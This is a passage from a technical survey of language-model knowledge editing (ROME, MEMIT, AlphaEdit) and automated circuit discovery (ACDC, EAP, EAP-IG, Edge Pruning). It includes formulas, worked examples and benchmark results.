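| $k_* = (0.6,\ 0.8)$, edited | 1.00 | 1.00 |
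| $(1, 0)$, common | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| $(0, 1)$, rare | 0.80 | 1.10 |

The edit succeeds in both cases. Taking $C$ into account makes the common key's output change less and the rare key's output change more, by even more than the edited key's output. Over the five stored keys, the total squared change falls from 2.08 to 1.37 times the squared correction. The formula therefore reduces the average change but gives little protection to a rarely used key that resembles the Space Needle's.

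### Finding the key and the value

To compute $k_*$, Meng and colleagues ran the model on about 20 short random texts, each followed by the subject's name, and averaged the activations at the last token of the name. The random texts make the key depend less on what comes before the name. Without them, a score combining the three measures described below fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

No formula gives $v_*$. ROME freezes all the weights, treats the MLP's output at "le" as a free vector $z$, and uses gradient descent to minimize

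$$\mathcal L(z) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log P_z(\text{Paris} \mid x_j + p)\; +\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the $x_j$ are random prefixes, and $p'$ is "The Space Needle is a". The first term rewards the answer "Paris". The second penalizes changes in how the model completes $p'$, so that it still describes the Space Needle as a tower.

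The search takes at most 20 gradient steps, and a complete edit of GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds on one graphics card. "Closed-form" describes only how ROME writes the vector into the weights. The edited model's output about the Space Needle depends largely on which vector the search finds.

### What one edit changes

Meng and colleagues built the CounterFact dataset to test such edits. It contains 21,919 false statements, each with rewordings and prompts about similar subjects. For example, after an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris, the model should still place other Seattle landmarks in Seattle. The success score is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The paraphrase score measures the same thing on rewordings. The neighborhood score is the share of prompts about similar subjects on which the model still gives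 the correct answer a higher probability than the new one.

These are the results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 statements, with a fresh copy of the model for each edit.

| Method | Success | Paraphrase | Neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one MLP matrix | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same, with a cap on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
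| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Edits made by fine-tuning either changed answers about other subjects or did not carry over to new wordings, while ROME largely avoided both problems. Knowledge Neurons barely changed the answers, which fits the low success rates that Niu and colleagues cited for it.

However, the scores are lenient because an edit counts as a success whenever the new answer is more probable than the old one. On the original prompts, the new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by 97.9 percentage points on average. The model favored the new answer much less strongly on paraphrases, where the average gap was 62.7 points.

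Other side effects don't show up in these scores. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to make Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, the model once described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. Fifteen volunteers compared generated texts for 50 edits and found ROME's more consistent with the new fact than those from capped fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent. The edits also work in only one direction. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris won't necessarily name it when asked for a landmark in Paris.

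### Many facts at once: MEMIT

ROME handles one fact at a time. To insert thousands together, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed MEMIT. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, both methods try to preserve old associations while storing new ones. ROME insists that the layer return the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT only asks for a small squared error. With the new keys in the columns of $K_1$ and the new values in the columns of $V_1$, the solution is

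$$\Delta = R K_1^\top\big(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top\big)^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - WK_1, \qquad C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb E[kk^\top]$$

In MEMIT, unlike in ROME, the scale of the covariance matters. The factor $\lambda$, typically 15,000, sets the weight of the old keys relative to the new ones. MEMIT makes a weaker edit but does less damage to other outputs. If we insert the single key from the worked example with $C_0 = \mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$, its output moves by only 0.42 of the correction, and the output for the common key $(1, 0)$ moves by 0.09 of it.

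MEMIT makes up for part of this loss by editing several layers. In GPT-J, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing with frozen MLPs to select layers 3 to 8. For each fact, gradient descent first finds a target for the residual stream at the last subject token after layer 8. MEMIT then edits layer 3 to close one sixth of the gap between the current state and the target, reruns the model, edits layer 4 to close one fifth of the remaining gap, and continues this way until layer 8, which is edited to close whatever is left. It reruns the model each time because every edit changes the inputs to the layers above it.

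After 10,000 simultaneous CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9% on success and 88.6% on paraphrases, while the neighborhood score fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. Making 10,000 edits one after another with ROME left all three scores at about 50%, as we would expect if the model were equally likely to favor the old or the new answer. ROME worked well for up to 10 edits and began to deteriorate at 32. For small numbers of edits, though, it generalized to paraphrases better than MEMIT, probably because of its exact constraint.

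Some kinds of fact were harder to change than others. All the methods compared had trouble with facts about which sport an athlete plays.

### Protecting old keys: AlphaEdit

MEMIT compromises between storing new facts and preserving the layer's outputs for old keys. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this compromise in *AlphaEdit* by allowing only weight changes that leave the outputs for a chosen set of old keys unchanged.

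They took 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, collected their keys in a matrix $K_0$, and computed the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$. An eigenvector with eigenvalue zero is a direction that none of these keys uses. If the columns of $\hat U$ are the unused directions, the matrix $P = \hat U\hat U^\top$ projects any vector onto them, and $PK_0 = 0$. For any change $\Delta$, it follows that

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

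so the projected change has no effect on the outputs for the preserved keys. AlphaEdit then looks for the $\Delta$ that minimizes

$$\|(W + \Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2$$

where $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits. The three terms store the new facts, keep the change small and protect the earlier edits. This problem also has a closed-form solution:

$$\Delta P = RK_1^\top P\,\big(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I\big)^{-1}$$

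In the two-dimensional example, suppose the only key to preserve is $(1, 0)$. Then $P = \mathrm{diag}(0, 1)$, and the edit can use only the second coordinate of $k_*$. Without the penalty on the size of the change, the output for $(1, 0)$ stays the same, and the output for $(0, 1)$ moves by 1.25 times the correction. If both keys had to be preserved, no direction would be free and AlphaEdit couldn't change anything.

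Real models come close to that situation, but the eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as unused if its eigenvalue is at most 0.01. This makes the algebraically exact guarantee approximate in practice, and it covers only the sampled keys.

They tested the method on 2,000 CounterFact edits in successive batches of 100.

| Model | Method | Success | Paraphrase | Neighborhood |
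|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | No edit | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| | ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| | MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |
| GPT-J | No edit | 16.2% | 18.6% | 83.1% |
| | ROME | 57.5% | 54.2% | 52.1% |
| | MEMIT | 98.6% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.8% | 96.4% | 75.5% |

On LLaMA3-8B, successive edits badly damaged the model under MEMIT but not under AlphaEdit. On GPT-J, MEMIT stored the new facts almost as well as AlphaEdit, which mainly improved the neighborhood score. Even with AlphaEdit, that score fell by 21.6 points on LLaMA3-8B. The algebra allows this drop because the neighborhood prompts were chosen to cover subjects that resemble the edited ones, and their keys may not be among those sampled.

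### Thousands of edits

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) showed before AlphaEdit that damage accumulates over successive edits. It applied up to 2,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J one at a time, and the neighborhood score declined steadily with both ROME and MEMIT. ROME forgot almost three times as many earlier edits as MEMIT and was more vulnerable to single edits that break the model.

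Suresh and Hariharan (2026) provide the best evidence on AlphaEdit's limits in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. Using the original code, they closely reproduced the success, paraphrase and neighborhood scores on all three original models. On LLaMA3-8B, for example, they measured 99.3%, 93.4% and 69.0%.

The replication team couldn't reproduce a score that compares the edited model's longer texts with reference articles. The original paper reported 32.4 for LLaMA3-8B after editing, and they got 3.4. Their score for the unedited model was also far lower, at 3.6 instead of 24.1, so the discrepancy probably comes from how the two teams computed the score. They left it as an open issue.

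They then continued to 10,000 edits, testing the model after every thousand. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits, the largest number in the original study, and deteriorated after about 5,000. Suresh and Hariharan note that AlphaEdit computes a limited number of unused directions, once, from a fixed sample. Each new edit also has to avoid the keys of all previous ones. This pattern would be explained if fewer and fewer directions remained available for new edits, but the experiment doesn't isolate this cause.

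Making many edits also weakened abilities unrelated to the edited facts. Models that were capable before editing got worse at reading comprehension, answering commonsense questions and refusing unsafe requests. Fang and colleagues had found no loss of general ability after 3,000 edits, but they used other benchmarks and didn't test refusals.

AlphaEdit's advantage carried over unevenly to the five newer models that Suresh and Hariharan tried. In Llama-3.2-1B, its success rate was 91.7%, but the neighborhood score dropped from 85.1% to 60.0%. They attribute the uneven results to assumptions about architecture that some newer models don't meet. Phi-3, for instance, merges matrices that the code requires to be separate.

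### Longer answers and generated text

Most of these tests only compare the probabilities the model assigns to two short answers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) used a more realistic test, which requires the generated text to contain the new answer. It compared ordinary models, which write from left to right, with masked diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps.

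Under this stricter criterion, a version of MEMIT for the masked diffusion model LLaDA produced the new answer on 91% of the original prompts but only 56% of the paraphrases. For Dream, another masked diffusion model, the rates were 97% and 51%. Differences between the models may explain part of the gap from the earlier paraphrase scores, so we can't tell from these results how much of it comes from the criterion.

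Answer length matters too. More than 98% of the new answers in CounterFact are a single token, but names of people and organizations are often longer. Park and Jo therefore took 200 facts for each answer length from another dataset. The table shows how often the edited models produced the full answer.

| Tokens in the new answer | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
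| 1 | 98% | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| 2 | 95% | 99% | 60% | 88% |
| 3 | 92% | 97% | 33% | 47% |
| 4 | 89% | 95% | 27% | 34% |

Success fell only slightly in the two models that write from left to right. In the other two, the edit often failed after the model had filled in part of the answer. The gradient search had optimized the new value only for a completely blank answer, and a partly filled answer puts the model in a different state. When Park and Jo included partly filled answers in the search, success on four-token answers rose from 27% to 73% in LLaDA and from 34% to 80% in Dream.

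They kept the edited layers and the formula for the weights the same. The low scores came mostly from a poorly chosen value, but they could have been mistaken for evidence that these models store facts somewhere else. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that a researcher has the wrong location.

### Does tracing tell us which layer to edit?

Meng and colleagues thought their edits supported their causal tracing results. When they applied ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL, edits worked best at the subject's last token and carried over to paraphrases best around layer 18. That token position and layer matched the average tracing results.

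An average over facts can hide how tracing relates to editing for individual facts. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, a fact with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 should be easier to edit there than a fact with a strong effect at layer 18. Hase and Bansal, with two colleagues at Google, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They edited each fact separately at nine of the model's 28 layers and measured how far the edit moved the new answer's probability towards 1. They also ran causal tracing on every fact, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time.

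At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The researchers then used regressions to see what predicted success:

| Information used in the prediction | Variance in edit success explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
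| Both | 94.8% |

Someone who already knows which layer ROME is editing learns almost nothing more from the trace of the individual fact.

ROME's average scores were above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation outside that layer for tracing to explain. Hase and Bansal also tested MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, and tried edits that erased a fact, strengthened it, or restored the model's answer to a noisy prompt. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the edit had to produce the right answer from a noisy prompt, the task most similar to causal tracing. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, another dataset, and the paraphrase and neighborhood scores.

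In these experiments, the success of erasing a fact didn't depend on the tracing results either. This is especially surprising because we might expect erasure to depend on where the fact is, whereas an overwrite might work anywhere, since the new signal can be stronger than the old one.

### Two different questions

Hase and Bansal argue that causal tracing answers a different question from the one editing depends on, not that it is wrong. Tracing shows which internal states carry information about the answer while the model processes a prompt, whereas editing requires knowing where a change in the weights would best alter that answer. Hase and Bansal also suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to do so.

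This reply seems right, but it weakens the original case for ROME. If an edit can succeed where the fact isn't stored, its success doesn't confirm that the fact was there. Tracing may still have helped in choosing the general approach because, as Hase and Bansal note, it drew attention to the last token of the subject, where edits work better on average. But tracing doesn't help in choosing a layer for each fact.

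Wang and Veitch's result with randomly chosen locations raises the same doubt. Comparing edits at two locations can be unfair if one edit is better made, so Wang and Veitch adapted methods for aligning whole models to search for the best possible edit at each location.

### Comparing localization methods with a sweep of edits

Other localization methods might still be better guides to where to edit. Chun and Hur, in *Comparative Analysis of Techniques for Locating Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, compared integrated gradients with causal tracing on GPT-2 XL. With scores averaged over 500 prompts, integrated gradients pointed to the first layers and causal tracing to the middle ones. Chun and Hur then edited the layers each method had identified.

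| Editing method | Layers chosen by | Edited layers | New answer given | Unrelated answers preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Integrated gradients | 1 | 65.6% | 56.9% |
| ROME | Causal tracing | 17 | 99.9% | 67.8% |
| MEMIT | Integrated gradients | 1–5 | 48.3% | 88.0% |
| MEMIT | Causal tracing | 13–17 | 64.4% | 81.9% |

Chun and Hur conclude that causal tracing is better at finding concentrated knowledge, while integrated gradients do more to preserve unrelated knowledge. Their results support the second claim only for MEMIT. With ROME, the layer chosen by causal tracing was better on both counts. They tested only two choices of layer per editing method, so we can't tell whether layer 17 is close to the best or only better than layer 1.

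Park and Jo made a more thorough comparison on LLaDA and Dream. They scored the MLPs at the last subject token by causal tracing, by multiplying each activation by its gradient, and by knockout, which sets the MLP outputs in ten neighbouring layers to zero. They also moved a four-layer MEMIT edit across the model and recorded its success at each position. The table shows how closely each of the other measures matched causal tracing's ranking of the layers, where 1 is perfect agreement.

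| Causal tracing compared with | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Knockout | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Success of edits | 0.98 | 0.33 |

The three localization methods agreed closely in both models. Park and Jo scored whole MLP outputs instead of neurons, averaged over many facts, and combined ten layers at a time. This removes much of the scatter that Meng and colleagues found in integrated gradients maps for individual facts, so the agreement between gradients and tracing need not conflict with their results or with Chun and Hur's. Combining layers also makes high correlations easier to obtain, since neighbouring windows share most of their layers.

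Even when the localization methods agreed with each other, they did not always predict where edits would work. In LLaDA, edits worked best in the layers with the strongest tracing effects. In Dream, the tracing effects faded after the early and middle layers, but edits worked well across a much wider range of layers. In DiffuGPT-m, another model in the study, tracing gave the strongest effect at the first token of the subject, but edits succeeded 91% of the time at the last token and only 62% of the time at the first.

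LLaDA's correlation of 0.98 is compatible with Hase and Bansal's result. Park and Jo compared averages across layers, using different facts for tracing and editing, whereas Hase and Bansal tested whether tracing a fact predicts how well that same fact can be edited. A range of layers can be good for both tracing and editing on average, even if differences between facts don't help choose a layer.

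Park and Jo chose the layers for their other experiments by testing MEMIT on 500 facts in every window of four layers. The best window was layers 4 to 7 in Dream but layers 7 to 10 in Qwen2.5, even though Dream's training started from Qwen2.5's weights.

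## Finding the circuit that carries a fact

Causal tracing can identify an MLP at the token "le" and an attention head at the token "of" without showing whether the head uses that MLP's output. Circuit methods also test the connections between components, so they can describe a route from the name of the building to the answer "Seattle".

### The model as a graph

Researchers first write the model as a computational graph whose nodes are the token embeddings, the attention heads, the MLPs and the output. The residual stream adds together the outputs of all earlier nodes, and each node takes this sum as its input, so the graph has an edge from every node to every later one. GPT-2 small has 158 nodes and 32,491 edges, counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately.

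Removing an edge means giving the receiving node a wrong version of one sender's output. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) define the input to a node $v$ as

$$\text{input}_v = \sum_{u}\big(i_{uv}\,z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\,z'_u\big)$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ is in the circuit and 0 if it isn't. $z_u$ is the output of $u$ in the current run, and $z'_u$ is its output on a corrupted prompt, such as one about the Eiffel Tower. A head can therefore receive the wrong version of an MLP's output while every other node still receives the right one. Patching the whole MLP would change its output for all of them.

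The aim is to find a small set of edges that behaves like the full model. With $\mathcal G$ for all the edges and $\mathcal C$ for those in the circuit, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write this as

$$\arg\min_{\mathcal C}\ \mathbb E_{(x,\tilde x)}\Big[D\big(p_{\mathcal G}(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\mathcal C}(y\mid x,\tilde x)\big)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad 1 - \frac{|\mathcal C|}{|\mathcal G|} \ge c$$

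Here $x$ is the clean prompt, $\tilde x$ is the corrupted one, and $D$ is usually the KL divergence. The constraint sets the sparsity. With $c = 0.98$, a circuit in GPT-2 small may have at most 649 edges. There are $2^{32{,}491}$ possible sets of edges, so no practical method can search them all.

Researchers usually report how well a circuit works as its faithfulness,

$$f(\mathcal C) = \frac{m(\mathcal C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

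where $m$ is a score such as the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with every edge removed. A value of 1 means that the circuit scores the same as the full model. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1–2% of the edges and a faithfulness of at least 0.85. A second test, completeness, removes the circuit and keeps everything else. If the rest of the model can still answer, the circuit has left something out, such as the second sender of an OR gate.

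### Removing edges one at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), the earliest of the three main search methods. ACDC starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it tests the incoming edges in turn by removing each one and measuring the divergence from the full model. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold $\tau$, ACDC removes the edge permanently. Otherwise it puts the edge back.

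Suppose a tiny model has four edges. The embeddings of "Space Needle" feed an MLP, the MLP feeds a head, and the head feeds the output. The fourth edge goes directly from the embeddings to the head. The divergences in this table are invented.

| Edges removed | Divergence from the full model |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Embeddings → head | 0.1 |
| MLP → head | 0.9 |
| Embeddings → MLP | 0.9 |
| Both edges into the head | 2.0 |
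| Head → output | 2.0 |

ACDC tests head → output first, then MLP → head, embeddings → head, and finally embeddings → MLP. The result depends on the threshold:

| Threshold $\tau$ | Circuit found | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | All four edges | 0 |
| 0.2 | Embeddings → MLP → head → output | 0.1 |
| 1.0 | Embeddings → head → output | 0.9 |
| 1.2 | Head → output | 2.0 |

At a threshold of 0.2, the circuit runs through the MLP, which a researcher might take as evidence that the MLP stores the city. At 1.0, the MLP isn't in the circuit. ACDC removes the edge from the MLP to the head because this raises the divergence by only 0.9, then keeps the direct edge because removing it would add another 1.1. At 1.2, ACDC removes both edges, because the threshold limits the increase in divergence from each removal but not the total, which is 2.0 here. The remaining edge carries no information about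 the building.

The order of the tests also matters. If ACDC had tested the direct edge first at a threshold of 1.0, it would have removed that edge and kept the route through the MLP, with a divergence of only 0.1. Conmy and colleagues report one case where the order changed their results.

In the best-known test of ACDC, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, all of which belonged to a circuit that researchers had already found by hand. But the method was sensitive to its settings. In two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, it performed poorly when it replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

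### Scoring all edges at once

ACDC needs a new run for each edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids this by applying the first-order estimate from attribution patching to edges. The estimated effect of corrupting the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\,\nabla_v L$$

where $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores of all edges for a pair of prompts, and the researcher keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

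Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks for which researchers had found circuits by hand. EAP matched those circuits better on two of the three. Its scores are meant to approximate the effects measured by activation patching, but in a small model that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variance in those effects and were about twice as large. The scores can still be useful if they rank the most important edges near the top. Syed and colleagues got better results by using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

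Choosing edges by their individual scores can also produce a disconnected circuit, even if the scores are exact. In the four-edge example, the exact effects of removing single edges are 2.0 for head → output, 0.9 for each of the two edges on the MLP route, and 0.1 for the direct edge. The three highest-scoring edges form the complete route through the MLP. But if we keep only two, we get head → output and one of the two MLP-route edges, which don't connect the name to the answer. The direct route would work better, with a divergence of 0.9, but the direct edge scores low because the MLP route is still intact when EAP scores it. Hanna and colleagues saw such broken routes on a grammar task, where removing dead ends from EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges left no edges at all.

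They proposed EAP-IG, which adds integrated gradients. It blends the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in several proportions and averages the gradient over the blends:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\Big(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\Big)$$

where $e$ and $e'$ are the embeddings of the two prompts. Five steps were enough. This reduces the saturation problem and also makes it possible to use the KL divergence as the loss. Plain EAP can't use it because the divergence from the clean run is at its minimum on the clean prompt, where its gradient is zero.

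One of their six tasks for GPT-2 small was factual: given "Tirana, the capital of", the model has to answer "Albania". The corrupted prompt names another capital, such as Brasilia. EAP-IG's circuits were more faithful than EAP's by at least 0.2 at every circuit size tested. On the task with John and Mary, though, both methods reached a faithfulness of only about 0.6 with the logit difference, while circuits based on actual patching soon passed 0.8.

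Hanna and colleagues also tested each task's circuit on other tasks. The circuit for naming a capital's country worked well for naming a country's capital, and vice versa. A third circuit, for naming a word's category (diamonds are gems), had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, whereas the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. These circuits seem to include general components for looking up a word's properties. A researcher who wants to change only what the model gives as Albania's capital therefore can't assume that everything in such a circuit is specific to that fact.

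### Learning which edges to keep

Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, searches over all the edges at once. It freezes the model's weights and gives each edge a mask, which replaces the binary value $i_{uv}$ in Hanna and colleagues' formula with any number between 0 and 1, so the receiving node gets a mixture of the clean and corrupted signals. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to keep the output close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes the number of edges kept down to a target. At the end, a cutoff such as 0.5 turns each mask into a 0 or 1. Bhaskar and colleagues added a second set of masks, which can switch off all of a node's outgoing edges at once, because the search had trouble reaching high sparsity without them.

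Since the masks change together, the method can in principle find combinations that EAP misses. In the example, the best solution with at most two edges is the direct route. Gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find it, but the objective doesn't favour the broken route.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods on the task with names in GPT-2 small, removing 96.6% of the edges each time.

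| Method | Divergence, 200 examples | Time | Divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Choosing between the two names at random gives a divergence of 0.69, so only Edge Pruning did better than chance at this sparsity. Edge Pruning has an advantage over EAP because it is trained to minimize the same divergence that the table reports.

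Edge Pruning also works on larger models such as CodeLlama-13B, where a circuit with 1,041 of the model's 3.87 million edges evaluated logical expressions with 79.25% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model. The search needed 32 graphics cards. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that even a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent the full model's computation. Its edges are enough to produce the same output, but the full model may normally use other edges as well or instead.

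### Circuits for facts

Most of these tests involve names, years or grammar. In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied circuit search to stored knowledge, mainly in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. They used ACDC's procedure with two changes. They removed each edge by setting its contribution to zero, and scored it by how much the log probability of the right answer fell. If the fall was smaller than a threshold, they discarded the edge.

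Circuits for 14 relations were built from a validation set made up almost entirely of items the model answered correctly, then tested on a separate set. The scores measure how often the right answer was among the ten most likely tokens.

| Relation | Edges | Validation: full model | Validation: circuit | Test: full model | Test: circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's language | 329 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
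| Capital city | 451 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Landmark's country | 278 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Person's native language | 92 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Color inside a fruit | 433 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Average of all 14 | | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

Random circuits of the same size scored zero on the test set, so the search found edges that matter. But the circuits kept anywhere from a fifth of the full model's performance, for fruit colors, to all of it, for languages. The test for capitals is uninformative because the full model got none of them right.

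On languages, the circuit found the right answer far more often than the full model. Yao and colleagues suggest that other components had been adding noise. A more specific explanation is that the search discards any edge whose removal makes the right answer more likely, because the scoring rule gives that edge a negative score, which is below the threshold. We would therefore expect the remaining circuit to do better than the model in some cases. Such a circuit is useful for finding out what the model could recall, but it isn't faithful in the sense of the objective above. A search that penalized any divergence from the full model would try to keep the discarded edges.

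To see what the parts of a circuit do, Yao and colleagues projected their outputs onto the vocabulary. They describe the circuit for "The official language of France is French" in detail:

- A relation head in layer 14 attends to the word "language" and promotes words related to languages.
- A mover head in the same layer attends to "France" and carries information from there to the last token. Its output already contains "French".
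- An MLP in layer 17 combines what these heads supply. After it, "French" is the top-ranked token in the residual stream at the last position.
- Later heads of both kinds raise the probability of "French" further.

The mover head performs the step Geva and colleagues called attribute extraction, but the rank of "French" improves gradually through the early and middle layers instead of jumping late. The components responsible were spread over many layers in the GPT-2 models and more concentrated in TinyLlama, a newer small model.

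The circuits also helped explain errors. When the model called Malaysia's currency "Malaysian", both this word and the correct "Ringgit" had gained support in the earlier layers, and a mover head in layer 15 then selected the wrong one. Rewriting the stored fact may be the wrong repair for a mistake like this, since the model already had the right answer available.

### What an edit does to the circuit

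Yao and colleagues then edited facts and traced the circuits again. In one example, they changed the model's answer to "Intel". Before the edit, a mover head in layer 15 attended to and copied the word "controller" in the subject. After an edit with ROME, the same head at the same position produced "Intel". ROME had put the new answer into the subject's representation, and the existing circuit carried it to the end of the prompt. When they instead fine-tuned the first MLP, that MLP promoted "Intel" so strongly that its output dominated the later layers.

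Both edits also made the model answer "Intel" when asked who created Windows Server. Yao and colleagues conclude that the edits may add a signal to the circuit without altering what the model had stored. This would explain why Hase and Bansal could edit facts at layers that tracing didn't identify.

The same mechanism seems to cause failures on questions that need two steps. After an edit changed a designer's home country from France to China, the model answered "China" when asked for the capital of the designer's home country. The mover head that had extracted the final answer in the original model now extracted the inserted word. However, the original model also answered correctly without the part of the question about the designer, so it may not have been reasoning in two steps.

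These are case studies of a few prompts in small models. Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024) made a more systematic comparison in *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing* by editing GPT-2 inside and outside its circuits. Their circuits are sets of individual weights instead of edges. They learned a mask that kept 5% or 50% of the weights while preserving the model's answers on a classification task, such as judging whether "A cat is a kind of animal" is true. They then fine-tuned either the circuit or its complement, with all other weights set to zero, on false statements such as "A British Shorthair is a kind of dog".

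Before editing, the 50% circuits gave the true answers a higher probability than their complements did. After editing, the complements gave the new answers a higher probability than the circuits did. Random halves of the model showed no such difference, and editing the full model worked best. So the circuits that held more knowledge of the subject were harder to edit, which is the opposite of what someone locating knowledge in order to edit it might expect.

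Two features of the experiment limit its conclusions. A circuit from a grammar task unrelated to animal categories resisted editing in the same way. The masks may therefore have selected weights that the model needs for almost everything, and Ge and colleagues found an unexpectedly large share of normalization weights in the masks. Also, setting the rest of the model to zero creates a network very different from the one people edit.

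### A common benchmark

Each new circuit method came with its own tests, which made the methods hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to fix this. Its circuit part uses four tasks: completing sentences about two people with the right name, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, and school science questions from the ARC test. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, each used only on tasks it does well. None of the tasks is plain factual recall, though the science questions come closest.

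The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarizes the curve in two numbers:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(\mathcal C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(\mathcal C_k)\big|\,dk$$

where $k$ is the share of edges kept. CPR rewards circuits that perform the task well, even if they outperform the model, as some of Yao and colleagues' circuits did. CMD measures the distance from the model's own behaviour, and 0 is best. These are some of the CMD scores:

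| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Llama | Arithmetic, Llama | Easy science, Llama | Hard science, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching of whole nodes | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

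Mueller and colleagues rank the version of EAP-IG that blends inputs best on average by both measures, though its lead is narrow and plain EAP did better on the difficult science questions. Scoring edges clearly beats scoring whole nodes, because including a node also includes all its outgoing edges. The benchmark did not test Edge Pruning, but it did test another method that learns masks. That method matched EAP-IG on the names task in GPT-2 small but needed too much memory for the larger models.

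Testing every edge by actual patching scored an excellent 0.02 on names in GPT-2 small but a poor 0.49 in Qwen. Because this method is slow, it was run on fewer examples, which may explain part of the gap. It also shares EAP's weakness of testing each edge while all the others are in place.

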